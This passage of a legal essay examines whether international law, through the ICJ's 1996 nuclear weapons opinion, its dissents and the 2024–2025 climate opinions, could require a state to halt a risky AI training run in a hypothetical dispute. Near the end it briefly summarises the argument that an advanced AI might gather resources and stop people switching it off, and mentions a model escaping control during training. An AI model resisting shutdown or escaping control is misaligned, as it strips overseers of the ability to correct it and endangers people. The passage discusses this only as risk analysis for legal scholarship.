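| C | Threatening or using them is unlawful if it violates the UN Charter's ban on force and fails the Charter's conditions for self-defence | Unanimous |
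| D | Any threat or use must also comply with humanitarian law and with treaties on nuclear weapons | Unanimous |
| E | Threat or use would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but the Court cannot say whether it would be lawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake | 7 to 7, decided by the President's casting vote |
| F | States must pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring them to a conclusion | Unanimous |

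The Court's reasoning deprived Part A of most of its effect, although Part A seems to help opponents of nuclear weapons. The judges observed that no rule requires a weapon to be specifically authorised before it is legal. States outlaw weapons by prohibiting them.

The Court then looked for a prohibition. Older treaties ban poison and poisonous gases, but their parties had never treated them as covering nuclear weapons. The conventions on biological and chemical weapons deal only with those weapons. Other treaties limit the testing, possession and deployment of nuclear arms. The Court thought these might foreshadow a general ban on use, but did not amount to one.

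The Court found no ban in customary law either. No state had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and opponents read this as evidence of a legal duty. The nuclear powers replied that the circumstances that might justify use had not arisen. Because states were deeply divided over the reason for non-use, the Court could not find *opinio juris*. It also considered a long series of General Assembly resolutions declaring the use of nuclear weapons illegal. The first, in 1961, passed by 55 votes to 20 with 26 abstentions, and several later ones also met substantial opposition. The opponents of nuclear weapons failed to establish a customary ban, and an advocate who claims that custom already specifically bans dangerous training runs has much less evidence than they had.

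Part E depends on two principles of humanitarian law. A state must never attack civilians, which also rules out weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets, and it must not cause combatants unnecessary suffering. The Court found the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with these requirements. However, Britain had argued that a small weapon fired at warships on the high seas might kill few civilians, and the Court did not think it knew enough to rule out every such case. It also felt it could not ignore each state's right to survive, or the policy of deterrence, in which states discourage an attack by showing they are ready to respond with nuclear weapons.

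### Old principles and new technology

Most of the principles behind Part E are older than the atomic bomb. The Court still applied them, because exempting new weapons would defeat the rules' humanitarian purpose. It held that they cover all weapons, "those of the past, those of the present and those of the future", which none of the nuclear powers had disputed.

The judges also pointed to the Martens clause, which first appeared in a Hague convention of 1899. Under its modern version, civilians and combatants whom no treaty protects are still protected by established custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. The Court called the clause an effective way to address the rapid evolution of military technology.

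Lawyers disagree about the clause's legal effect. On the narrow reading, it is a reminder that customary law still binds states where no treaty applies. Britain took this position before the Court and argued that anyone who claims a weapon is unlawful must still identify a customary rule against it. On the broad reading, humanity and public conscience are legal standards that can make a weapon unlawful by themselves. The Court did not choose between the readings. It cited the clause to confirm that humanitarian law applies to nuclear weapons, which no participant in the case seriously disputed.

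On either reading, the clause belongs to the law of armed conflict, so it does not apply to a company's computation in peacetime. State B might instead cite Corfu Channel, where the Court said that elementary considerations of humanity are even more exacting in peace than in war. But in that case they supported a duty to warn ships about a known minefield, and a duty to forbid an activity that may turn out to be harmless would go much further.

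The reasoning about new weapons is more useful to State B. A general principle applies to inventions its drafters never imagined, unless something in the principle excludes them. State A therefore cannot escape the no-harm rule just by pointing out that the rule predates AI training. State A needs an argument about the rule's content, such as the one about physical consequences.

### The casting vote and the undecided question

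One of the Court's fifteen seats was vacant, and the judges split seven to seven on Part E. President Mohammed Bedjaoui of Algeria used his casting vote to adopt it.

The judges agreed more than the tied vote suggests. The Court put both sentences of Part E to a single vote, and some judges who accepted the first rejected the second. Shahabuddeen agreed in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Shahabuddeen* that the use of nuclear weapons would violate humanitarian law, but he voted against Part E because of the exception. Judges Christopher Weeramantry of Sri Lanka and Abdul Koroma of Sierra Leone likewise thought every use unlawful. Together with the seven who voted for Part E, these three made ten of the fourteen judges who considered the use of nuclear weapons at least generally illegal. Of the other four opponents, Stephen Schwebel of the United States and Gilbert Guillaume of France believed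 that some uses could be lawful, Rosalyn Higgins of Britain criticised the Court for failing to decide, and Oda had not wanted the Court to answer at all.

Critics describe the second sentence of Part E as a *non liquet* ("it is not clear"), a court's declaration that the law provides no answer. Schwebel called it an "astounding conclusion" that the Court should have no opinion on the most important question about the use of force. He recalled that the drafters of the Statute had added general principles of law to the Court's sources so that it would never have to make such a declaration.

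Judge Vladlen Vereshchetin of Russia defended the result. He argued that a court settling a dispute between two parties may have to fill a gap in the law, but the General Assembly had asked only what the law was, so the Court should report if it was unsettled. He compared the prohibition of nuclear weapons to an unfinished building that states, not judges, would have to complete. Some states have since extended the prohibition through the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, but it binds only its parties, and no nuclear-armed state has joined.

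Shahabuddeen denied that there could be a gap in the law. If states are free to do whatever the law does not prohibit, then without a rule they may use nuclear weapons, and if they need authorisation, they may not. Either starting point gives an answer, so the Court should have decided which one applied to an act that could end civilisation.

### Shahabuddeen's argument about sovereignty

Mohamed Shahabuddeen, a judge from Guyana, quoted the fourteenth-century historian Ibn Khaldun, who wrote that laws rest on the effort to preserve civilisation, and concluded that the survival of the human species is the ultimate purpose of any legal system. In the UN Charter, states resolved to save "succeeding generations" from war, so they assumed that there would be such generations. If humanity died out, states would disappear too, and nobody would be left to hold rights or owe duties under international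 law.

He then cited a 1983 statement by the UN Secretary-General that the world's nuclear stockpile equalled 16 billion tons of TNT, more than 5,000 times the explosive power used in the Second World War. He also collected documents in which states had acknowledged that nuclear war could destroy humanity, including a General Assembly text adopted by consensus in 1978, the preambles of regional treaties and several agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. He did not claim that every use of a nuclear weapon would lead to extinction. He relied on the risk, because the world cannot wait to see whether a particular use destroys the species before judging that use.

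This left the Court with a dilemma. Recognising a right to use nuclear weapons would mean recognising a right to do something that could extinguish civilisation, but denying the right seemed to contradict the Lotus judgment. In a footnote he recalled Herodotus's story of King Cambyses of Persia, who asked his judges whether he could marry his sister. They found no law that allowed it, but they found one that allowed the king to do as he pleased.

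Shahabuddeen offered four ways out:

1. An act that could destroy humanity would also destroy neutral states. It therefore cannot count as self-defence, and the Charter's ban on force prohibits it.
2. The Charter and the Court's Statute assume that humanity will continue, so by implication they prohibit an act that would defeat this assumption.
3. Even without a prohibition, the freedom that the Lotus judgment leaves to states does not extend to acts that would destroy the basis on which states exist.
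4. The Lotus judgment does not govern such acts, so a state may perform them only if international law authorises it to.

The most fundamental argument concerns the basis of statehood. The Lotus judgment itself described international law as regulating relations between "co-existing independent communities". Shahabuddeen inferred that sovereignty exists only within a framework of many sovereign states, each of which limits the others. If one state were free to annihilate the rest, their sovereignty would mean nothing. He concluded that no prohibition is needed to remove this freedom, because "a State can have no such right to begin with". Similarly, a tenant's freedom to do anything the house rules do not mention does not include demolishing the building.

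He developed the fourth solution at greatest length. France, Turkey and every other state would have continued to exist whatever the outcome of the Lotus case, so its judges had no reason to consider an act that could end them all. Since then, the Charter had restricted the use of force, states had become more dependent on one another, and a few of them had acquired the power to destroy the entire system. For acts of that magnitude, he reversed the presumption and required authorisation. He thought a legal order that presupposes human survival could not give it. He expressly left open whether the Lotus presumption was obsolete in general.

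Inferring a binding rule from a legal system's purpose is open to attack. A national constitution also assumes that the nation will survive, yet a judge would hesitate to strike down a reckless defence policy on that ground alone. The requirement of authorisation also conflicts with the majority's observation about Part A. The claim about the limits of sovereignty is harder to dismiss because it is an interpretation of the freedom on which the other side relies, not an addition to the duties that states have accepted, and anyone who invokes sovereignty has to explain how far it extends.

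### How other judges treated the same freedom

Weeramantry reached a similar conclusion differently. In his dissent he traced limits on warfare through Hindu, Buddhist, Christian, Islamic and other traditions, and argued that radiation would violate the rights of future generations. He did not think a credible legal system could contain a rule permitting the destruction of the civilisation it serves. He also refused to extend a peacetime dictum from the Lotus case to the conduct of war, where, under the Martens clause, an act is not lawful merely because no treaty prohibits it. Much of his reasoning depends on humanitarian law, so it applies to AI training less fully than Shahabuddeen's does.

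Koroma relied partly on the sovereign equality of states, a founding principle of the UN Charter. He took it to mean that a state must not injure another, and argued that fallout in countries outside the war would violate it. His argument does not depend on an armed conflict, and it leads State B back to the no-harm rule through the Charter.

Bedjaoui was more cautious. He had voted for Part E, but he used his declaration to prevent states from reading it as permission. He wrote that the Lotus judgment came from a period when there were few international institutions and the law mainly kept independent states out of one another's way. The judges in 1927 inferred permission from the absence of a prohibition, whereas the International Court of Justice in 1996 did not rule either way. He added that it would be foolhardy to place one state's survival above the survival of all mankind. These were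 his own views, and the Court did not adopt his account of the Lotus judgment in its reasoning.

Guillaume drew the opposite inference from the same answer. He argued that states are bound only by rules they have consented to, so they remain free to act where the law is silent. He cited the Lotus judgment and the Court's 1986 ruling in Nicaragua v. United States, which held that only rules a state has accepted can limit its armaments. On his view, State B's objection fails unless State A has consented to a relevant rule, although consent to a broad custom may be enough.

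Guillaume also argued that no legal system can deprive one of its subjects of the right to defend its existence. Judge Carl-August Fleischhauer of Germany similarly suggested that no legal system may demand a subject's suicide. Both judges wanted to protect a state under deadly attack, so their arguments don't help State A, which nobody is attacking. The Court confirmed that self-defence is a response to an armed attack. A rival's progress in AI is not an armed attack, even if State A argues that its security depends on building the model first.

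Schwebel warned his colleagues not to confuse the international law they had with the law they needed. He noted that the five permanent members of the Security Council had deployed nuclear weapons for fifty years with the support of many allies, and that most other states had accepted in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 that the five could possess them until disarmament. He thought this practice prevented any general ban from forming. Yet he also wrote that no one could accept as lawful a use of nuclear weapons that could kill many millions and make much of the earth uninhabitable. His example of a use that might be lawful was a nuclear depth charge against a submarine about to launch its missiles. Schwebel gave more weight to deterrence than any other judge, but he agreed with Shahabuddeen about the extreme case. He relied on humanitarian law rather than the nature of sovereignty, but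 he did not read the Lotus presumption as permitting global destruction.

### The Marshall Islands cases

In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had carried out 67 nuclear tests, filed applications with the Court against all nine states that have nuclear weapons. Relying on the duty in Part F, it claimed that the nine had failed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. It did not ask the Court to declare the weapons illegal. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. The other six did not consent, so the cases against them went no further.

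In October 2016 the Court dismissed the remaining three cases without reaching the merits, because no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed. It required proof that each respondent was aware, or could not have been unaware, that the Marshall Islands positively opposed its views. The Marshall Islands pointed to a conference in Mexico two months before it filed, where it had said that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to fulfil their legal obligations. The Court found this statement too general because it did not identify what any particular state had done wrong. Britain had also not attended the conference. The vote was nine to seven in the cases against India and Pakistan. In the British case it was eight to eight, and the President's casting vote again decided the outcome.

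Judge Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade of Brazil dissented in all three. He argued that earlier cases had not required such awareness and that the new test would make the Court harder to reach. On the merits, he found a customary duty to disarm in decades of UN resolutions. He thought the Court was wrong in 1996 to dwell on the survival of a hypothetical state when the survival of humankind was at stake. He wanted international law to start from the needs of human beings and peoples, and denied that a handful of states could block a rule by practising deterrence.

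His dissents show that the 1996 reasoning still had a supporter on the bench, but they add no authority to it, since his colleagues never ruled on the merits. Under the majority's decision, a diplomatic note that merely passes on the company's estimate would give State A knowledge of the risk without creating a dispute. State B should also name in the note the obligation and the conduct it considers a breach, and give State A time to reply before filing a case.

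### Applying the opinion to a training run

The obvious difficulty with relying on these texts is that a dissent is not law. A court may use it only as it would use scholarly writing, for the quality of its reasoning. State B can rely on the majority of the International Court of Justice for two narrower points: general principles apply to new technology, and states have a general obligation to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states. The Court softened this environmental duty in wartime because it did not think environmental treaties could have been meant to take away the right of self-defence. State A has no comparable excuse for allowing a commercial project in peacetime.

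The opinion also concerned weapons used against other countries in war. The Court declined to consider a state's use of nuclear weapons within its own borders because no government had addressed it. Parts C, D and E therefore do not cover a computation in State A's data centres. But Shahabuddeen derived the argument about sovereignty from the coexistence of states, not from the laws of war, so it would apply in peacetime to any act of sufficient magnitude.

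State A's best reply is that the Court never condemned the possession of nuclear weapons. The Court held that possession may suggest a readiness to use them, but that whether this is an unlawful threat depends on the circumstances. It declined to rule on deterrence. Training a model creates a capability, which is more like building a weapon than firing one. Nuclear arsenals also carry a continuing risk of accident or escalation. If the chance of a full-scale nuclear war were 0.5% a year, it would reach about 22% over fifty years. State A could ask why international law should forbid a single training run with a 1% chance of catastrophe when it has tolerated the risk from nuclear arsenals for decades.

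State B has two answers. First, states dealt with nuclear possession in a treaty that names who may have the weapons and obliges its parties to negotiate disarmament, and they have no comparable treaty on AI. Second, a stored warhead is normally harmless until somebody decides to fire it, but a model that escaped control during training could cause harm without anyone deciding to use it. These answers weaken the comparison with nuclear possession, but it still partly applies to a model that becomes dangerous only when someone misuses it.

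The fact that nobody trains a model in order to cause harm matters less. Intent would matter if State B alleged genocide, as the Court noted when it considered that argument. But supporters of deterrence also claimed a peaceful purpose, saying they kept nuclear weapons so that nobody would ever use them. Shahabuddeen asked what an act could do to the community of states, whatever the purpose of the act.

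Scale and probability are harder issues. Shahabuddeen's argument concerns acts that could annihilate mankind and bring states to an end. Most states would probably survive a disaster that killed 800 million people, even though it would be the worst in history. State B therefore needs to know which outcomes the company's 1% covers. If the assessors attribute a tenth of it to human extinction, only 0.1% is relevant to this argument, and the rest falls under the no-harm rule. Shahabuddeen referred to a "clear and palpable risk" but gave no numerical threshold, so here too a judge would have to demand credible evidence first.

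That evidence was overwhelming for nuclear weapons. The Court had testimony from Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the Marshall Islands, and governments had acknowledged the danger in many documents. Shahabuddeen relied on that record to distinguish nuclear arms from other weapons of mass destruction, because states had not acknowledged in the same way that those other weapons could end humanity. The nearest equivalent for AI is the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They did not mention extinction or call the training of such models unacceptable.

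Shahabuddeen's argument also doesn't fully cover State A's conduct, because he denied that a state has the right to risk annihilation by its own act, while State A would merely leave a company alone. He did write that a civilised society does not knowingly allow itself to be destroyed, but he did not work out a duty to restrain private firms. State B can draw that duty from Corfu Channel, then use the argument about sovereignty to answer State A's claim that permitting the run is simply an exercise of its freedom.

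The dissent can help a judge interpret the no-harm rule without being a rule of its own. If the judge is unsure whether the no-harm rule extends to software, the dissent would give the judge a reason to prefer the reading that does not leave each state free to risk the existence of all the others. That reason is strong when there is good evidence of an extinction risk, and weak when the evidence is one company's guess. This use of the dissent also leaves State A free to forbid the training run, since none of the judges suggested that sovereignty prevents a state from giving up a dangerous technology.

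## The climate opinions of 2024 and 2025

If a judge hesitates to extend the no-harm rule to software, State B can point out that courts recently applied general law to climate change. Smelter fumes involved one country injuring its neighbour, whereas every state contributes to climate change and every state suffers from it. In 2024 and 2025, two international courts gave opinions finding that states have binding duties under more general rules as well as under the climate treaties. Some governments had argued that these treaties, the product of three decades of negotiation, contained all the relevant law. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights gave a third opinion in 2025, which relied mainly on human rights.

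The climate treaties left large gaps. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (1992) aims to stabilise greenhouse gases at a safe level but sets no binding emissions targets. The Kyoto Protocol (1997) set targets for a list of mainly industrialised countries, but the last agreed period ended in 2020. Under the Paris Agreement (2015), each party writes its own plan for cutting emissions, and the agreement's compliance committee cannot settle disputes or order a remedy. None of the three binds a state that has not joined it.

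### The Law of the Sea Tribunal

A commission of small island states went first to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a court in Hamburg that interprets the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The 1982 convention has no provision on greenhouse gases, but it defines marine pollution broadly, as substances or energy that people introduce into the sea and that cause harm or probably will. On 21 May 2024 the judges unanimously held that greenhouse gas emissions meet this definition, which brought them under the convention's existing duties.

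ITLOS's press release *Tribunal Delivers Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 31* (2024) reproduces the Tribunal's answers, under which states must take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control marine pollution from greenhouse gas emissions. This is a duty of due diligence, and the Tribunal called the standard "stringent" because emissions carry high risks of serious and irreversible harm to the sea. The standard can be stricter still where the pollution reaches other states, although what a state must do in practice varies with its resources. States must also assess any planned activity, public or private, that may cause substantial pollution, and include cumulative effects in the assessment. According to a summary by the law firm Fietta, *ITLOS delivers unanimous advisory opinion on obligations of UNCLOS Parties*, states must ensure that private actors under their jurisdiction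 comply.

The word "stringent" does not specify how much a government must do. In *Understanding Stringent Due Diligence in the ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2024), Eugene Cheigh complains that the Tribunal did not clarify the term. A commentator in The Hindu reads the duty as very general and thinks gradual cuts would satisfy it, even if emissions never stopped. EJIL: Talk!'s *“Stringent Due Diligence”, Duties of Cooperation and Assistance to Climate Vulnerable States* notes that the Tribunal also did not address the consequences of a breach.

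State B could not use the convention against a training run unless the run polluted the sea. But it can argue that the Tribunal's reason for a strict standard applies here, since a global catastrophe would also be serious and irreversible. State A would reply that the Tribunal referred to high risks, and that a 1% risk is not high.

### How the Court applied an old duty to the climate

In March 2023 the UN General Assembly, led by the Pacific island state of Vanuatu, asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires of states on climate change and what the legal consequences are if they fail to comply. The Court answered on 23 July 2025 and was unanimous on every point. The paragraph numbers below refer to the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025).

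The Court stressed that it may only identify existing law and cannot anticipate rules that states have not yet made (para. 100), so it had to present any duty it found as already binding on them. Most governments agreed that customary law obliges a state to prevent significant harm to the environment (para. 132), but some argued that the duty covers only direct harm across a border, whereas climate change is cumulative and global (para. 133). The Court rejected this limit. It recalled that its 1996 nuclear weapons opinion had described a duty to respect the environment of other states and "of areas beyond national control", and concluded that the duty extends to global environmental concerns, including the climate system (para. 134).

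The Court took a broad duty from its earlier decisions and asked whether anything confined that duty to older kinds of harm. It did not look for a separate custom on greenhouse gases, with its own state practice and *opinio juris*. State B wants a court to reason the same way about AI training.

Some governments also argued that the climate treaties were *lex specialis*, special rules that displace general ones on the same subject. The Court applied the International Law Commission's test, under which a special rule displaces a general one only if the two are actually inconsistent or the parties intended to exclude the general rule (para. 167). It found neither (paras 168–171). This finding would help State B if State A argued that governments chose to leave AI training unregulated when they largely excluded research and development from the Council of Europe's AI convention. Leaving a subject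 out of a treaty does not show that the parties meant to exempt it from general law.

Custom also binds states that have not joined the climate treaties. A state that complies fully and in good faith with the treaties probably meets most of its customary duties (para. 314). A state outside the treaties may meet those duties by cooperating in an equivalent way. If it does not cooperate, it bears "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies comply with custom (para. 315). The Court could use the treaties as a benchmark because nearly every state has accepted them. No treaty provides a similar benchmark for training runs, which makes it hard for State A to prove compliance and leaves State B without an agreed standard for alleging a breach.

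### What stringent diligence requires

The duty is still one of due diligence, so a state must use all the means reasonably available to it (para. 135). What this requires usually depends on the state's circumstances. The Court nevertheless thought it could set a general standard for the climate, because the risk is "indisputably established" and all states contribute to it and are affected by it (para. 137). Like the Tribunal, it called the standard stringent, and it required heightened vigilance and prevention (para. 138).

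Under the opinion, a diligent state does several things:

- it passes and enforces rules that cover public and private operators (paras 281–282);
- it actively seeks the scientific information it needs to judge how likely and how serious the harm is (para. 283);
- it takes account of current international standards, including non-binding ones and recommended technical practices (para. 287);
- it assesses the risks, and gives particularly significant projects an assessment of their own (paras 295–298);
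- it notifies and consults other states when this is necessary to work out how to prevent the harm (para. 299).

Rich states must do more than poor ones, but limited means do not excuse undue delay or exempt a state altogether (paras 290–292).

Under Pulp Mills, State A could assess the data centre and ignore the model. The Court's 2025 opinion partly closes that loophole. It described the environmental impact assessment as one expression of states' more general duty to assess environmental risks, and held that a climate assessment must consider the specific character of the risk (para. 297). It also mentioned a project's "downstream effects" (para. 298), such as the burning of oil that a new well produces. For a training run, the downstream effects are what the finished model does. The Court was still writing about environmental risks, but it is now hard to argue that an assessment may cover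 only the site.

The Court's reference to non-binding standards might also help State B. If governments agreed on recommended tests for dangerous capabilities, a court could ask why State A had not required them, even if State A had never promised to. California's rules on safety frameworks would count for less, because they are one U.S. state's domestic law and the Court was referring to international standards.

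### Many sources and private companies

Greenhouse gases come from billions of activities, most of which would be harmless on their own. The Court held that the combined acts of many states and private parties may create a risk of significant harm, even when one state's share is hard to identify (para. 276). The duty can therefore apply even when the conduct is diffuse (para. 279).

A state also cannot defend itself by pointing out that companies produce the emissions, because it is responsible for its own failure to regulate those companies (para. 428). The wrongful act is the breach of the duty to protect the climate from emissions, not the emissions themselves. The Court's examples of possible breaches include subsidies for fossil fuels and licences to explore for them (para. 427). If State A had given the company tax relief for its data centre, State B could cite that as well as the lack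 of regulation.

A court can find a state responsible for a wrongful act "whether the act causes harm or not" (para. 433). Only reparation requires a sufficiently direct and certain link between the act and a particular injury, which the Court would neither presume nor treat as impossible to prove (paras 435–436). State B mainly wants to stop the training run, since compensation after a global catastrophe would be worth little. A state in breach has a duty to end its wrongful conduct even before any damage occurs (para. 445).

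But State B must show a breach. State A would not be liable simply because it had hosted something dangerous. The Court declined to consider whether states owe anything for harm caused by lawful acts (para. 105), and it found that the polluter-pays principle does not apply directly between states unless a treaty provides for it (para. 160).

### The duty to cooperate

The Court found a separate customary duty to cooperate in protecting the environment. It did refer to practice for this duty, citing the UN Charter, a 1970 declaration on friendly relations between states, and many environmental instruments (para. 140). It linked cooperation to prevention, reasoning that states may achieve nothing meaningful if they act without coordination (para. 141).

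States do not have to conclude a treaty, but they must make good-faith efforts to find appropriate forms of collective action (para. 304). They have some discretion over how they regulate emissions, but may not use it as an excuse for refusing to cooperate or claim that their contribution is entirely voluntary and beyond scrutiny (para. 306). The customary duties also provide a standard for judging whether existing treaties are still adequate (para. 307).

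The case for cooperation on AI is similar, because a government that stops a dangerous training run may achieve little if the developer or a competitor trains the same model elsewhere. If the duty to cooperate extended to such risks, State A would have to discuss the run with State B in good faith and could not simply reply that its technology policy is a domestic matter. State A would not breach the duty merely because the talks ended in disagreement.

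The Charter's commitment to international cooperation covers economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems, so it is broad enough to include dangerous technology. The customary rule the Court identified is narrower, because the instruments it cited were mostly about the environment. State B would have to rely on the Charter for the general commitment and persuade a court that the Court's reasoning about uncoordinated efforts also applies to AI.

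### Who may invoke an obligation owed to all

The Court held that the duties to protect the climate system are owed to all (*erga omnes*), including the customary duty to prevent significant cross-border harm, because all states share an interest in global environmental commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas (para. 440). States owe their main duties under the climate treaties to all the other parties (paras 440–441).

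Any state may therefore invoke another's responsibility for a breach of the customary duties (para. 442). An injured state can claim reparation for its own losses. A state that is not injured may not claim anything for itself, but it may demand that the responsible state stop the wrongful conduct, give assurances against repetition, and compensate the actual victims (para. 443). Where several states are responsible, an injured state can proceed against each separately without bringing all of them before the court (paras 430–431).

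The limit on remedies would matter little to State B, which wants the run to stop. The duty to end a wrongful act may require a government to revoke the measures that constitute it (para. 447), which here could include a permit for the run. Standing does not create jurisdiction, however, so State B would still need State A's consent to a lawsuit.

It is also uncertain whether states would owe a duty about AI training to all other states. The Court wrote of rules on "global common goods, such as the climate system", and "such as" leaves room for others. Humanity's continued existence would seem to qualify if the atmosphere does. But the Court was discussing shared spaces that no state owns, whereas most of the harm from a rogue model would fall on people and property within national borders. The classification may not matter for State B, because the ordinary no-harm rule already protects each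 state that a foreign activity threatens. It matters more if State B does not object and a state facing no particular danger wants to.

### The General Assembly's vote

On 20 May 2026 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the opinion, again at Vanuatu's initiative. Like the opinion, it is not binding. IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, reports that 141 states voted in favour and 28 abstained. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against. The Assembly called on all states to comply with their obligations to prevent significant harm to the climate, cooperate in good faith and protect human rights. It also asked the Secretary-General to report in 2027 on ways to advance compliance, and it put the subject on its agenda for 2028.

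The American delegate stated her government's objections before the vote, according to an automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *General Assembly* (2026). She said that the opinion does not bind states because the Court gave it without their consent, and that the climate treaties are the only source of climate obligations. She also rejected a duty to prevent harm to the global climate as a whole, which she said "would impermissibly interfere with each state's sovereign rights" to regulate its own energy policy. Saudi Arabia also objected that the resolution gave the impression of new or extended obligations.

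An advisory opinion is not binding, as the delegate said, but if the Court described custom correctly, the custom itself binds states. The Court had also already considered and rejected the argument that the treaties are the only source. The objection about sovereignty is more relevant to AI, because a government could make it about technology policy in almost the same words. Taken broadly, the objection would rule out any duty to prevent cross-border harm, since every such duty limits what a state may allow at home. The United States insisted on such a limit for Canada in Trail Smelter.

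The American delegate objected to a duty towards the climate as a whole, but she did not deny that a state must prevent direct harm to its neighbours. A training run has features of both kinds of harm. The danger might be global, like climate change, but it would come from one identifiable project in one host state, like the fumes from the Trail smelter.

The vote is far stronger evidence of *opinio juris* than the divided early votes against nuclear weapons. It supports the Court's reading of the duty as it applies to the climate, but it does not show what governments think about AI. Some of the 141 might vote differently if the same duty threatened an industry they hoped to attract. The position of the United States would also carry particular weight. In the North Sea cases, the Court looked in particular at the practice of states whose interests a rule specially affects, and a rule on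 training runs would affect few states as much as the United States, where several of the leading developers are based.

### Comparing a training run with the climate

The table sets the features on which the Court relied beside those of the invented training run.

| Feature | Climate change | Training run in State A |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in danger | Every state | Every state, if the catastrophe is global |
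| Who creates the danger | Public and private emitters in all states | Private developers in a few states |
| How the harm arises | From the sum of emissions over many years | Possibly from a single run |
| What is harmed | The climate system and other parts of the environment | Mainly people, perhaps through weapons, disease or failing infrastructure |
| Harm so far | Measured and significant | None of the kind the assessors fear |
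| State of the evidence | Agreed assessments by an established international body | Expert estimates that differ widely |

The upper rows favour State B. The Court called climate change a "quintessentially universal risk", and a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would also fit that description. The passages on private actors apply to an AI company as easily as to an oil company. Causation might even be simpler to establish, because investigators would not have to divide the blame for one training run among nearly 200 countries.

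The Court required states to consider how activities under their control combine with others (para. 276), and it held that conduct can trigger the duty even if it is insignificant in isolation (para. 277). This reasoning answers State A's likely excuse that other countries will train similar models anyway and that its own run adds little to the danger. If each run carried a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and the risks were independent, a hundred runs would together carry a chance of about 9.5%.

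The comparison with AI is weakest on evidence. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through which governments commission reviews of climate research, published its first assessment in 1990. By 2025 states had accepted its main findings many times, and the Court could treat its reports as the best available science without choosing between rival experts. The Court found that the accumulation of greenhouse gases already "is causing" significant harm (para. 278).

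A court hearing State B's case would have no comparable scientific consensus to rely on. The General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI only in August 2025, and prominent researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe range from practically zero to well above 10%. Judges can resolve expert disputes, as in Trail Smelter, but this one concerns an event that has never happened. The Court did say that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay prevention (para. 293), and State B would have to rely on this precautionary reasoning far more heavily than the small island states did.

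Even if State A's model could help solve climate change, for example by making energy cleaner, State A would still have to examine the training run. The Court expects states to use readily available technology to reduce a risk, but says they should use it with prudence and caution if it creates further risks (para. 286).

### What a court would have to find

To extend the duty, a court would first have to address the word "environment", which appears in nearly every relevant holding. It could rely on the broader no-harm principle in Corfu Channel, from which the Court noted that it had derived the environmental duty (para. 133). A court could derive another duty from the same principle, covering catastrophic harm from technology. Alternatively, it could read "environment" to include the people in it. The 1996 opinion described the environment as "the living space, the quality of life and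 the very health of human beings" (para. 155), and a pandemic or a failed power grid would damage all three. But this reading would make almost any injury environmental, so a judge who wants a rule with limits should prefer Corfu Channel.

The court would also need evidence of a real risk. It would have to assess that risk objectively (para. 300), so neither State B's fears nor State A's confidence would settle the matter. The company's own 1% estimate would be a good start, but a judge would still want to know how the assessors reached it, whether independent experts find the path to catastrophe plausible, and whether tests on earlier models support any step in that path.

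How strict the duty would be is harder to predict. The Court based the stringent standard largely on the risk being beyond serious dispute, which State B cannot show. But the Court also said that the required care increases with both the probability and the seriousness of the harm (para. 275). That leaves room for a demanding standard where the probability is low but the possible loss is enormous, so a court could reasonably require a great deal of State A without calling the standard "stringent".

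Finally, State B would have to show that diligence requires State A to refuse permission for the run. Neither climate opinion requires such a refusal, even for fossil fuels. Governments can cut emissions over decades and adjust their plans as the evidence improves. A developer can also proceed gradually, using smaller models and testing between stages, and a court would probably accept such a plan if it reduced the risk. State B would have a better chance if it asked State A to suspend the run until State A has completed a proper assessment, because a government that has not assessed the danger would struggle to show that it has used all the means at its disposal.

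## The argument from precaution and the right to life

The climate opinions relied on agreed science, whereas State B has one contested estimate. Three law professors in Hong Kong have tried to build a duty that doesn't depend on scientific agreement. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Their argument has four steps:

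1. Advanced AI carries a risk of human extinction that is uncertain but not zero.
2. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so states may not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse for ignoring a grave threat.
3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats to their lives, including uncertain ones, as well as to refrain from killing them.
4. States must therefore regulate the development of AI, whether a government or a company carries it out.

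The professors chose human rights law partly because several courts and committees already hear human rights complaints, while an international court with jurisdiction over a dispute about AI is hard to find. The human rights argument would also help State B if a court limited the no-harm rule to the environment.

### A risk that is not zero

Druzin and colleagues divide the danger into two problems. The control problem is how people can keep control of a system more intelligent than they are, and the alignment problem is how to make the system's goals match theirs. A system with almost any goal would have reasons to gather resources and stop people from switching it off, so it might harm them without being hostile. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of the researchers surveyed thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear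 war.

They distinguish between risks that scientists agree exist, risks that scientists accept as possible but cannot quantify, and risks whose existence scientists dispute. They put extinction by AI in the third group and do not claim that it is likely.

A risk that is merely "not zero" is a weak starting point here, as it was under the no-harm rule, and courts that apply precaution ask for more. In a case on electronic cigarettes, which the professors cite, the EU's Court of Justice required authorities to act once they knew of "serious scientific information" about a possible risk to health. The survey is a poor substitute because it records what researchers believe without showing how the harm would occur.

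State B at least has the company's own estimate. The difficulty is greater for a state whose developers publish none.

### What precaution requires

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, a state facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

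This rules out only the excuse that State A was waiting for proof. State A could still argue that a measure would not work or would cost too much. Principle 15 also provides that states should apply precaution "according to their capabilities", and it concerns the environment.

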